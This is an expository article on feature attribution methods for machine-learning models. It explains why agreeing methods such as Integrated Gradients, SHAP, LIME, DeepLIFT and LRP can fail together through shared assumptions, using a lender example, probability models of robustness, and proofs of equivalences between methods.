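# Shared assumptions that make agreeing attribution methods fail together

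## What attribution methods compute and why people compare them

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, and returns a score for each feature, such as each column of a loan application or each pixel of a photo. The score represents how much the feature contributed to the prediction. Engineers use these scores to find out why a model went wrong, and companies use them to tell people why a model turned them down. In the United States, the law requires a lender who refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that those reasons have to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

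Take an invented lender whose model adds up risk points and refuses anyone above 8. The model has three features: the number of missed payments ($x_1$), debt in multiples of yearly income ($x_2$), and a marker for a short credit history ($x_3$, either 1 or 0). Its whole formula is

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 + 4x_3.$$

One applicant has missed 3 payments, owes two years' income and has a short credit history, so $x = (3, 2, 1)$ and the score is $3 \cdot 2 + 4 = 10$. The lender refuses the application. Which reason should come first in the refusal letter?

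The model $f$ turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number, which for a classifier is the score of the class in question. The baseline $x'$ is a reference input in which every feature counts as absent. Here it is a row of zeros, meaning no missed payments, no debt and no short history. The attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$.

### The methods and their formulas

The simplest method is the gradient, $\phi_i = \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes a little. For the applicant, the gradients are 2, 3 and 4. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. On a linear model with no constant term, these products add up to the output. On the lender's model they are 6, 6 and 4, which add up to 16, although the applicant has only 10 points.

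Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted the scores to add up. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(p(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x.$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and the point $p(t)$ moves from the baseline $x'$ at $t = 0$ to the input $x$ at $t = 1$. These attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

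Occlusion, which needs no gradients, sets one feature to its baseline value and measures the drop in output, $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_d)$.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value is the average amount that feature $i$ adds on arrival, over all orders in which the $d$ features could arrive:

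$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The formula doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be "present". For SHAP, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the expected output given the known features, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. That expectation is hard to compute, so SHAP tools often treat the features as independent and fill in the absent ones from background data.

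LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model around one prediction. In its common form it switches random subsets of features off, queries the model on each variant, and fits a weighted linear regression:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 .$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ stays on and 0 if it goes off, $x_z$ is the resulting input, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to variants close to the original. (LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the explanation short.)

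Below are the attributions for the refused applicant from five of these methods and from two settings of LIME without the penalty. Every method that needs a baseline uses zeros.

| Method | Missed payments | Debt | Short history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
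| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| LIME, all variants weighted equally | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| LIME, weight falls to a third per removed feature | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 13 |

Six of the ten points exist only because missed payments and debt occur together. The methods give different results because they use different conventions for crediting this joint effect, not because of an arithmetic mistake. Occlusion credits all six points to each of the two features, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values split them. With LIME, the reason listed first in the refusal letter depends on a tuning constant, which is somewhat concerning for a legal document.

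Two more methods work only on neural networks, because they pass credit backwards through the layers. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which replaces the gradient at each nonlinear unit with the average slope between baseline and input. Chaining those slopes back to the input gives a multiplier $m_i$ for each feature, and the feature's attribution is $\phi_i = m_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Shrikumar and colleagues compare DeepLIFT with gradient times input on a unit whose output is 0 until its input passes 10 and then rises one for one. At an input of 11, the output is 1. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline assigns 1 to the input, while gradient times input assigns it 11 and implicitly assigns −10 to the unit's threshold.

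Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output $f(x)$ as a stock of "relevance" and shares it out layer by layer. Each unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The relevance that reaches input feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. LRP is really a family of such rules; Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several, including one that adds a small constant to the denominator so that the division doesn't blow up near zero.

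Image researchers also use Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient, but at every rectified linear unit (a unit that passes positive values and blocks negative ones) it also discards any negative signal on the way back. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each feature map in that layer records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, producing a coarse heat map of regions.

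### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given input. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a heat map that highlights the tumour looks right to a radiologist, but it is unfaithful if the network's score came from a marker in the corner of the scan.

A trained model usually has no true attribution to check a computed one against. This is partly because nobody can tell what a network relies on by reading its millions of weights. But even for the lender's model, which is fully transparent, the question "how many of the six joint points belong to missed payments?" has no answer until somebody picks a convention.

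Experiments don't easily solve this problem. The obvious test is to delete the top-scoring features and check whether the output falls. It might fall because those features mattered, or because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish artifacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

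Researchers have since proposed many numerical measures of faithfulness, but these conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues examined three well-known ones. Infidelity compares the output change that the attributions predict for a perturbed input with the actual change. Sufficiency keeps only the top features and checks whether the prediction stays about the same, and comprehensiveness removes them and checks whether it changes sharply. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. An auditor therefore has to decide what "faithful" should require before judging which of two explanations is more faithful.

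Comparing attribution methods with each other is much easier than testing whether they are faithful. It requires a second method and a way to measure similarity, but no ground truth or theory of faithfulness.

### Measuring agreement

Raw scores from different methods are on different scales, so most comparisons use ranks. Spearman's rank correlation looks at the whole ranking. With $n$ features, and $\delta_i$ the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

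$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

when there are no ties. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 to −1 (reversed order). Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the head of the list: the number of features that appear in both methods' top $k$, divided by $k$.

Suppose one method ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same features 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. The squared differences sum to 8, so the rank correlation is $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. The top-3 overlap is 1 because both methods rank the same three features highest, but the top-1 overlap is 0. All three numbers describe the same pair of explanations, so saying that two methods "agree" means little without naming the measure and, for top-$k$ overlap, the value of $k$.

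### How practitioners met the disagreement problem

The best-known study of such comparisons, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), began with interviews of 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work in American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often met conflicting explanations. They mostly described conflict as a different set of top features, a different order among them, or a feature that counts for the decision under one method and against it under another. Hardly anyone cared about the raw values, because 24 of the 25 thought those weren't comparable between methods.

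Krishna and colleagues then measured how often the methods conflict. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model), the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used criminal-risk records from the American COMPAS tool, German credit applications, news sentences and photographs. On a neural network for the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news text, which has far more features, two methods usually placed fewer than 10% of their top features at the same rank.

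The top features overlapped somewhat more on COMPAS, partly because the dataset has only seven features and the comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven must share at least three, so the overlap can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average about 0.71.

The amount of disagreement also varied widely between pairs of methods. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently disagreed. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 over image regions, while that between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over pixels. Some of the agreeing pairs are closely related. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already proved that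 certain methods coincide exactly on certain networks.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. According to the paper's appendix, the defendant for each pair of methods was the one on whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, 68% of the responses described the explanations as mostly or completely in disagreement. Participants who saw some disagreement then had to say which explanation they would rely on. They picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their reasons had little to do with the case at hand:

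- 33% of the reasons appealed to a method's theory or to how recent its paper was.
- 32% said that one explanation fitted intuition better.
- 23% said that LIME and SHAP are the tools for tabular data.

The second reason is the worrying one, because it leads analysts to choose explanations for their plausibility. An analyst who keeps the explanation that matches what they already believed will rarely discover that the model does something unexpected, which was much of the point of explaining it.

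Fourteen participants said they also met conflicts in their daily work. Seven of them resolved these by personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, or twelve people. The sample is small and came from people who already used these tools, so it is better evidence of how practitioners reason than of how common each approach is.

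Later work has explained much of the conflict. For methods that score a feature by removing others, *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two choices: how a method credits interactions between features, and whether removing a feature takes account of its correlation with the rest. The first choice explains the disagreement in the lender example. Missed payments score 0 points when added alone to the baseline, 3 under the Shapley value and 6 under occlusion, and these differences come entirely from the interaction with debt. The methods agree when features neither interact nor depend on each other. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies random sampling as another cause, since it can make repeated runs of SHAP on the same input give different results.

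Changing the model can also change which features rank highest. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets, and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. A lender who blames the attribution method for this disagreement would be mistaken, because it comes from the difference between the models.

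The way people judge explanations seems to have changed less. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), educators tended to trust whichever explanation matched their beliefs about students. None of them trusted the LIME explanation most for one course, but 81.8% did for a similar course. *XALIGN* (October 2026) described users as still lacking a streamlined way to understand why explanations differ.

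All of this research tries to explain why methods disagree, while agreement tends to be taken as a good sign. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a paper on cloud security, reports that LIME and SHAP picked the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 flagged decisions, and counts this as "strong evidence" that its explanations are consistent. Krishna and colleagues wrote that consistent explanations from several methods can give practitioners a coherent understanding of a model. They also suggested that methods disagree more on complex models because the methods become more likely to produce "differently false explanations". But false explanations can also be alike, so agreement between methods may not be reassuring.

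## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Suppose three attribution methods all place missed payments among the top reasons for a refusal. The usual argument for trusting this agreement is that independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each method wrongly flags an unimportant feature one time in five, and the methods err independently, all three will flag it with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or less than 1% of the time. The philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) generalized the argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. If $n$ methods of detecting something each go wrong independently with probability $p_0$, they all go wrong with probability $p_0^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Wimsatt called a result "robust" if it holds up across several independent methods of detecting it.

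*XALIGN* applies this reasoning to attributions. It compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models) on a random forest that predicts which German loan applicants are bad risks. Having less than 100 marks in savings counts against an applicant under all three methods, which is consistent with the forest's decision rules. The paper treats such agreement as stronger evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but adds that agreement doesn't make the model correct, fair or causally valid.

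That claim is modest and reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an artefact common to all three techniques. Two of the three estimate the same quantity, the Shapley value. In the same data, all three also agree about applicants' other instalment plans, but there the forest's rules indicate the opposite. A count of three methods against one can't settle the matter, and neither can the rules, because *XALIGN* counts them without regard to how many applicants each one affects.

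Many researchers have used agreement between methods to test the quality of explanations. VXAI, a catalogue from the German research centre DFKI of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 19 studies that judge explanations by comparing them with the output of other methods. Some of these studies pick one trusted method as the reference, often SHAP. Seven measure the similarity among several methods and assume that high agreement means the methods are converging on a reliable explanation. The catalogue also cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues (2020) that checking one method against another may only pass on the biases they share.

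### The objection to "agreement as evaluation"

The practice became popular through a dispute about attention weights, the numbers that set how much information a language model takes from each word of its input. They look like importance scores, and researchers often displayed them that way. In 2019 Jain and Wallace tested this reading by ranking the words of each input in three ways: by attention weight, by gradient times input, and by leave-one-out (occlusion applied to words). The rankings correlated weakly, and they concluded that attention is not explanation.

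Other researchers accepted the test and tried to build models that passed it. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), for instance, changed how a network represents its input so that its attention weights correlated better with Integrated Gradients, and presented the higher correlation as a gain in faithfulness.

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues named this practice "agreement as evaluation" and argued against it. They used five text datasets to compare five attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP (which estimates SHAP values using Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which estimates them using DeepLIFT). They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The methods' average correlation was 0.43 on an older recurrent network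 and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer.

So the attribution methods fail the same test that attention weights failed. If the test is valid, at most one of the five methods comes close to the right answer on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues rejected the test instead. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important. Without a known correct ranking, they argued, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

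Their decision to leave out two pairs of methods matters more here than the averages. They excluded Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP because the similarity of the algorithms biases the comparison. For DistilBERT on sentences from film reviews, Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.50 with Grad-SHAP but only 0.05 with DeepLIFT. Including the related pairs would have raised the average without improving any explanation, which is a flaw when agreement is used to measure quality.

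The 2021 paper recommended diagnostic tests of each method. The longer version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), instead suggests trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit human intuition for the task. This seems like a step backwards, since fit with intuition measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

This objection is mostly about low agreement, which can occur without any method being wrong. High agreement can still be evidence. If two people independently pick the same suspect out of a line-up, the police have learned something, but how much depends on why the two might have picked the same person. A small probability model makes this precise.

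### What a shared failure does to the probabilities

The numbers in this model are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for attribution methods in general. Suppose a feature has a 0.5 probability of mattering to a prediction. A method "flags" a feature if it ranks that feature among its top few. Each method has a 0.8 probability of flagging a feature that matters and a 0.2 probability of flagging one that doesn't.

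If the methods err independently, each one that flags the feature multiplies the odds that the feature matters by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Two methods bring the odds to 16 to 1, three to 64 to 1, and ten to about a million to 1.

Now add one possibility. With probability 0.15, some assumption behind all the methods breaks, and then every method flags the feature whether it matters or not. When $k$ methods all flag the feature, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable that outcome is if the feature matters than if it doesn't) becomes

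$$\frac{0.15 + 0.85 \cdot 0.8^k}{0.15 + 0.85 \cdot 0.2^k}.$$

Since the prior odds are even, this ratio $L$ gives the probability that the feature matters as $L/(1+L)$.

| Methods, all flagging the feature | Probability it matters, independent errors | Probability it matters, possible shared failure | Probability that the shared failure occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
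| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When a shared failure is possible, the third method adds nothing, and ten unanimous methods are weaker evidence than one method alone. Even when a feature matters, each working method misses it one time in five. Usually about two of the ten would miss it, and all ten flag it with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. If the shared assumption has broken, all ten flag the feature every time. Unanimous agreement is therefore better evidence of a broken assumption than of ten correct answers, and once the assumption has broken, the agreement gives no information about the feature.

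A little disagreement between methods can then make it more likely that the feature matters. Suppose that in this model a broken assumption makes each method flag the feature with probability 0.95 instead of 1. The probability that the feature matters is 0.67 if all ten methods flag it, 0.85 if nine do, and 0.96 if eight do.

The drop in probability at ten methods depends on each method missing important features fairly often, so it isn't a reason to look for methods that disagree. If working methods never erred, the probability would level off at 0.87 instead of falling as methods were added. That ceiling is the more robust result because it depends only on the prior and the chance of a shared failure. With a 0.15 chance that all the methods fail together, neither adding methods nor making them more accurate can raise the probability above 0.87. A rarer shared failure raises the ceiling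 but still matters. If the chance is 1 in 100, ten unanimous methods give a probability of 0.92, whereas independent errors would give near certainty.

The same arithmetic also applies when every method leaves a feature out. If a broken assumption can make all of them miss a feature, their agreement is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The model simplifies one by Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*. Their main example is a police line-up. Drawing on experiments with eyewitnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They add a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the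 start, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues point to an ancient precedent. Under the rules of the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, a defendant whom all 23 judges condemned to death went free. (They caution that their curves for this case are only rough, partly because judges talk to each other.)

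Another of their examples is perhaps closer to software. Cryptographers check whether a number is prime with a randomised test that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Repeated runs are independent, so $k$ runs all fail with probability at most $4^{-k}$, and enough runs should push the risk below any target, such as $2^{-128}$. But all the runs use the same computer. Over a month in ordinary memory, the chance that a stray error flips the one bit that makes the program accept everything is about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$. More runs can't reduce the risk below that, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the target. Proving that the runs are independent doesn't remove this risk, because the proof doesn't cover memory errors.

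A shared failure can be partial. Gunn and colleagues note that if a compromised test still discriminates a little, confidence first falls as agreeing results accumulate, then rises again towards certainty. But that rise can take a great many results, and few analysts have more than a handful of attribution methods to run.

### Illusory robustness

Wimsatt saw the same danger in scientific practice. Robustness requires methods that are at least partially independent, and scientists who wrongly assume independence get what Wimsatt called "illusory robustness". The essay's main case comes from evolutionary biology. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted the essay in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*.

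Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups of organisms to survive and multiply. By the late 1970s biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and nearly all predicted that it would matter only under extreme conditions seldom found in nature. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles in the laboratory and found it strong enough to overwhelm opposing selection on individuals.

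Wade re-examined the models to see what had gone wrong and found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which biased the models against group selection. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction usually have much more effect. Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, and five models made all of them. The modellers had no common agenda, as some were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical. Wimsatt traced the pattern to a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals.

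The case has two lessons for anyone comparing attribution methods. First, methods can fail together even when no single flaw is present in all of them. Each model made at least three of the five assumptions, so any two models had at least one in common, but the common assumption could differ from pair to pair. Second, adding a similar method may not reveal a shared error. A thirteenth model built in the same way would probably have agreed with the others, whereas an experiment that needed none of the five assumptions exposed the problem.

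### Independent of what?

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that agreement between methods can be good evidence even when the methods are not as different from each other as possible. The paper uses the history of Brownian motion as an example. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water under a microscope. He tried pollen from other plants, and then ground-up minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion each time. These experiments were nearly identical and shared most of their possible sources of error, so they were poor by any general standard of independence. But the mineral dust still gave Brown the evidence he needed, because it ruled out the idea that some vital force in living matter moved the grains.

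According to Schupbach, a further detection of a result adds support when it can distinguish the favoured hypothesis from a particular rival explanation that earlier detections had not ruled out. The new detection should be very likely if the favoured hypothesis is true and very unlikely if the rival is true. How much support it adds depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence, so ruling out a far-fetched rival adds little.

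In the probability model, when three methods that could all fail together flag a feature, the probability that it matters is 0.79. If a fourth method with the same weakness also flags the feature, the probability falls to 0.77. If the fourth method is instead one that is no more accurate but doesn't need the shared assumption, its agreement raises the odds by the full factor of 4 and the probability to 0.94, which is higher than any number of additional methods of the original kind could raise it.

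Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and still support a hypothesis less together than each does alone. So a list of differences between two attribution methods doesn't establish that their agreement is strong evidence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that agreement can raise confidence somewhat without any proof of independence, much as two methods raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.79 in the model above, but that reaching high confidence requires showing independence for every false assumption involved.

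Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it applies to agreement among theoretical models, such as simulations of an epidemic. That a policy would work in the real world doesn't explain why several simulations predict it will, unless the simulations are adequate for the question. Similarly, Harris argues, a person's weight explains the reading on a bathroom scale only if the scale works.

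Attribution scores seem to be in the same position as the scale. When two methods flag the same feature, the network's reliance on that feature explains their agreement only if both methods can detect that kind of reliance. An auditor who assumes they can has already assumed much of what the agreement was supposed to show.

Attribution methods may agree because they favour the same kinds of words, whether or not the language model relies on those words. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) examined the four tokens (words or pieces of words) that each of six attribution methods scored highest in pairs of sentences. For three of the methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients or gradient times input, about 10% of these tokens were punctuation marks. The researchers doubted that the model relied on punctuation,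 since nearly every sentence ends in a full stop, and they didn't find the same pattern in the other methods. The methods that agreed most with each other and with human annotators also favoured similar classes of words.

Two methods may both highlight a noun because the network relied on it, or because both tend to give nouns high scores. Adding another method with the same tendency can't show which explanation is right. Agreement with the annotators can't either, because they may favour the same words for their own reasons. Testing the methods on a sentence in which the network is known to rely on a comma could separate the two explanations, by showing whether the methods highlight the comma or still favour the nouns.

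Calls for checking explanations with several methods often skip this step. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, urge researchers to validate claims about explanations across methods. They measured how much the heat maps of three chest X-ray networks changed during further training. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an average overlap of 0.78 between the early and late versions, against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's maps were more stable than InceptionV3's, with overlaps of 0.69 and 0.64. This disagreement refutes the claim that one network has more stable explanations than the other regardless of method. Agreement would have been less informative, because both methods are relatives of Grad-CAM that use gradients at the same layer, and a matching result couldn't have ruled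 out an error caused by that shared approach.

Two methods are therefore independent only with respect to a particular rival explanation of their agreement. Suppose LIME and Integrated Gradients are both run on the lender's model with a baseline of zeros, and both rank the short credit history first. Only LIME uses random sampling, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. But if the ranking comes from the zero baseline, both methods will reproduce it, as will every other method that uses that baseline.

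## Methods that share a formula

On some networks, two attribution methods can be the same function written in two ways, so they always return the same scores. Running the second then only checks the software. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Marco Ancona and colleagues worked out when this happens for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with its standard "Rescale" rule, and LRP with the "epsilon" rule, which adds a tiny constant to the denominator.

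### One chain rule with different slopes

Each unit in a typical neural network adds its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, to get a total $z$, then outputs $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed function. For a rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. A feature affects the network's output along many paths through these units. The chain rule gives the gradient by multiplying the weights and the slopes $\sigma'(z)$ along each path, then adding the products from all the paths.

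Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP and DeepLIFT do the same calculation with a different number $g$ in place of each unit's slope:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{\text{paths from } i}\Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod g(z)\Big).$$

| Method | $g(z)$ at each unit | Baseline $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(z)$ | zero |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $\sigma(z)/z$ | zero |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $(\sigma(z)-\sigma(z'))/(z-z')$ | chosen by the user |

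Here $z'$ is the unit's total when the network receives the baseline.

The result is least obvious for LRP. Suppose unit $j$ holds relevance $\sigma(z_j)M_j$, where $M_j$ is some multiplier (1 for the output unit). An input to that unit with value $x_i$ and weight $w$ receives the share

$$\frac{w x_i}{z_j}\,\sigma(z_j)\,M_j \;=\; x_i\cdot w\cdot\frac{\sigma(z_j)}{z_j}\cdot M_j .$$

The lower unit's relevance is therefore its own value times a new multiplier, which contains one more weight and one more factor $\sigma(z)/z$ than the previous one. Repeating this step layer by layer down to the features gives the formula above. In code, LRP needs only a five-line replacement for the gradient of each activation function.

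For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So LRP equals gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, as *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) had already shown.

The proof assumes that LRP's denominator includes the bias, but some versions of LRP leave it out. The unit in the earlier DeepLIFT example has a threshold of 10 and outputs 1 at an input of 11. LRP assigns that input $11/(11-10) = 11$ if the denominator includes the bias, which matches gradient times input, and $11/11 = 1$ if it doesn't, which matches DeepLIFT. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, where it holds for both versions.

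LRP also equals DeepLIFT if the network has no biases, the baseline is zero and $\sigma(0)=0$. Every $z'$ is then zero, so the two expressions for $g$ are the same. The result holds for tanh units as well as ReLUs.

Integrated Gradients does not change the slopes. It averages the whole gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $t$ multiplies every unit's total by $t$, so no unit switches on or off. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and its average is the gradient at the input. For such a network, all four methods give identical attributions when the baseline is zero.

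### A worked example

Consider a network with two ReLU units,

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),$$

at $a=1$, $b=2$. The first unit has a total of 4 and is on, while the second has a total of −1 and is off. The output is 4.

The gradient is $(2, 1)$, so gradient times input gives $(2, 2)$. LRP assigns all 4 points of relevance to the first unit, then half of them to each feature. DeepLIFT's slopes are $4/4 = 1$ and $0/(-1) = 0$, the same as the units' ordinary derivatives. The gradient is also $(2, 1)$ at every point on the line used by Integrated Gradients. All four methods therefore attribute equal importance to $a$ and $b$.

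Occlusion with zeros disagrees. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 4 to 2, a drop of 2, while setting $b$ to zero lowers it to $\mathrm{ReLU}(2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$, a drop of 3. Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion, too, is the input times an average gradient, but the average runs over points where only one feature changes:

$$\phi_i = x_i\int_0^1 \partial_i f(x_1,\dots,t x_i,\dots,x_d)\,dt .$$

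As $b$ rises from 0 to 2 with $a$ fixed at 1, the second unit stays on until $b$ reaches 1. The gradient for $b$ is 2 before that point and 1 after it, so the average is 1.5 and the score is 3. The other four methods use only points where the second unit is off, so their scores omit the effect of $b$ on that unit.

Four matching maps of this kind count as one piece of evidence. In the probability model of the previous section, if four independent methods flagged a feature, the odds that it matters would be 256 to 1. Here the first method multiplies the odds by 4 and the other three leave them unchanged. Of the five methods, only occlusion adds information to the first.

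### What breaks the match

Biases are the most common cause. If we add a bias of 0.8 to the second unit, it becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+0.8)$. At $(1,2)$ the input to the ReLU is −0.2, so the unit is still off and the output is still 4. But at the zero baseline, the unit is now on.

| Method | No biases: $a$, $b$ | Bias of 0.8: $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| LRP | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
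| DeepLIFT | 2, 2 | 1.2, 3.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, 2 | 1.2, 3.6 |
| Occlusion | 2, 3 | 2, 3.8 |
| Shapley value | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 3.3 |

The four methods split into two pairs. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients still match because the network has a single hidden layer. Each unit's total changes at a steady rate as the input moves along the line, so DeepLIFT's slope equals the unit's average gradient. In deeper networks, the totals in later layers don't change steadily, and the product of the average slopes no longer equals the average of the slopes' product. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually stayed close to Integrated Gradients, especially on simple models.

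Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they display, DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores, while gradient times input missed GATA. LRP also reduces to gradient times input for the ReLU variant used in the network's hidden units, so an analyst who checked LRP against gradient times input would have found perfect agreement even though both missed GATA.

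Sigmoid units break the match more severely. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at a total of zero, so LRP's factor $\sigma(z)/z$ becomes very large when the total is close to zero. At $z=0.01$ it is about 50, while a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. LRP then concentrates its scores on a few features, and in the 2018 experiments it failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks of sigmoid units. With tanh units, LRP and DeepLIFT still agree if there are no biases, but gradient times input differs from both. For a single tanh unit with an input of 3, LRP and DeepLIFT assign 0.995 and gradient times input assigns 0.03.

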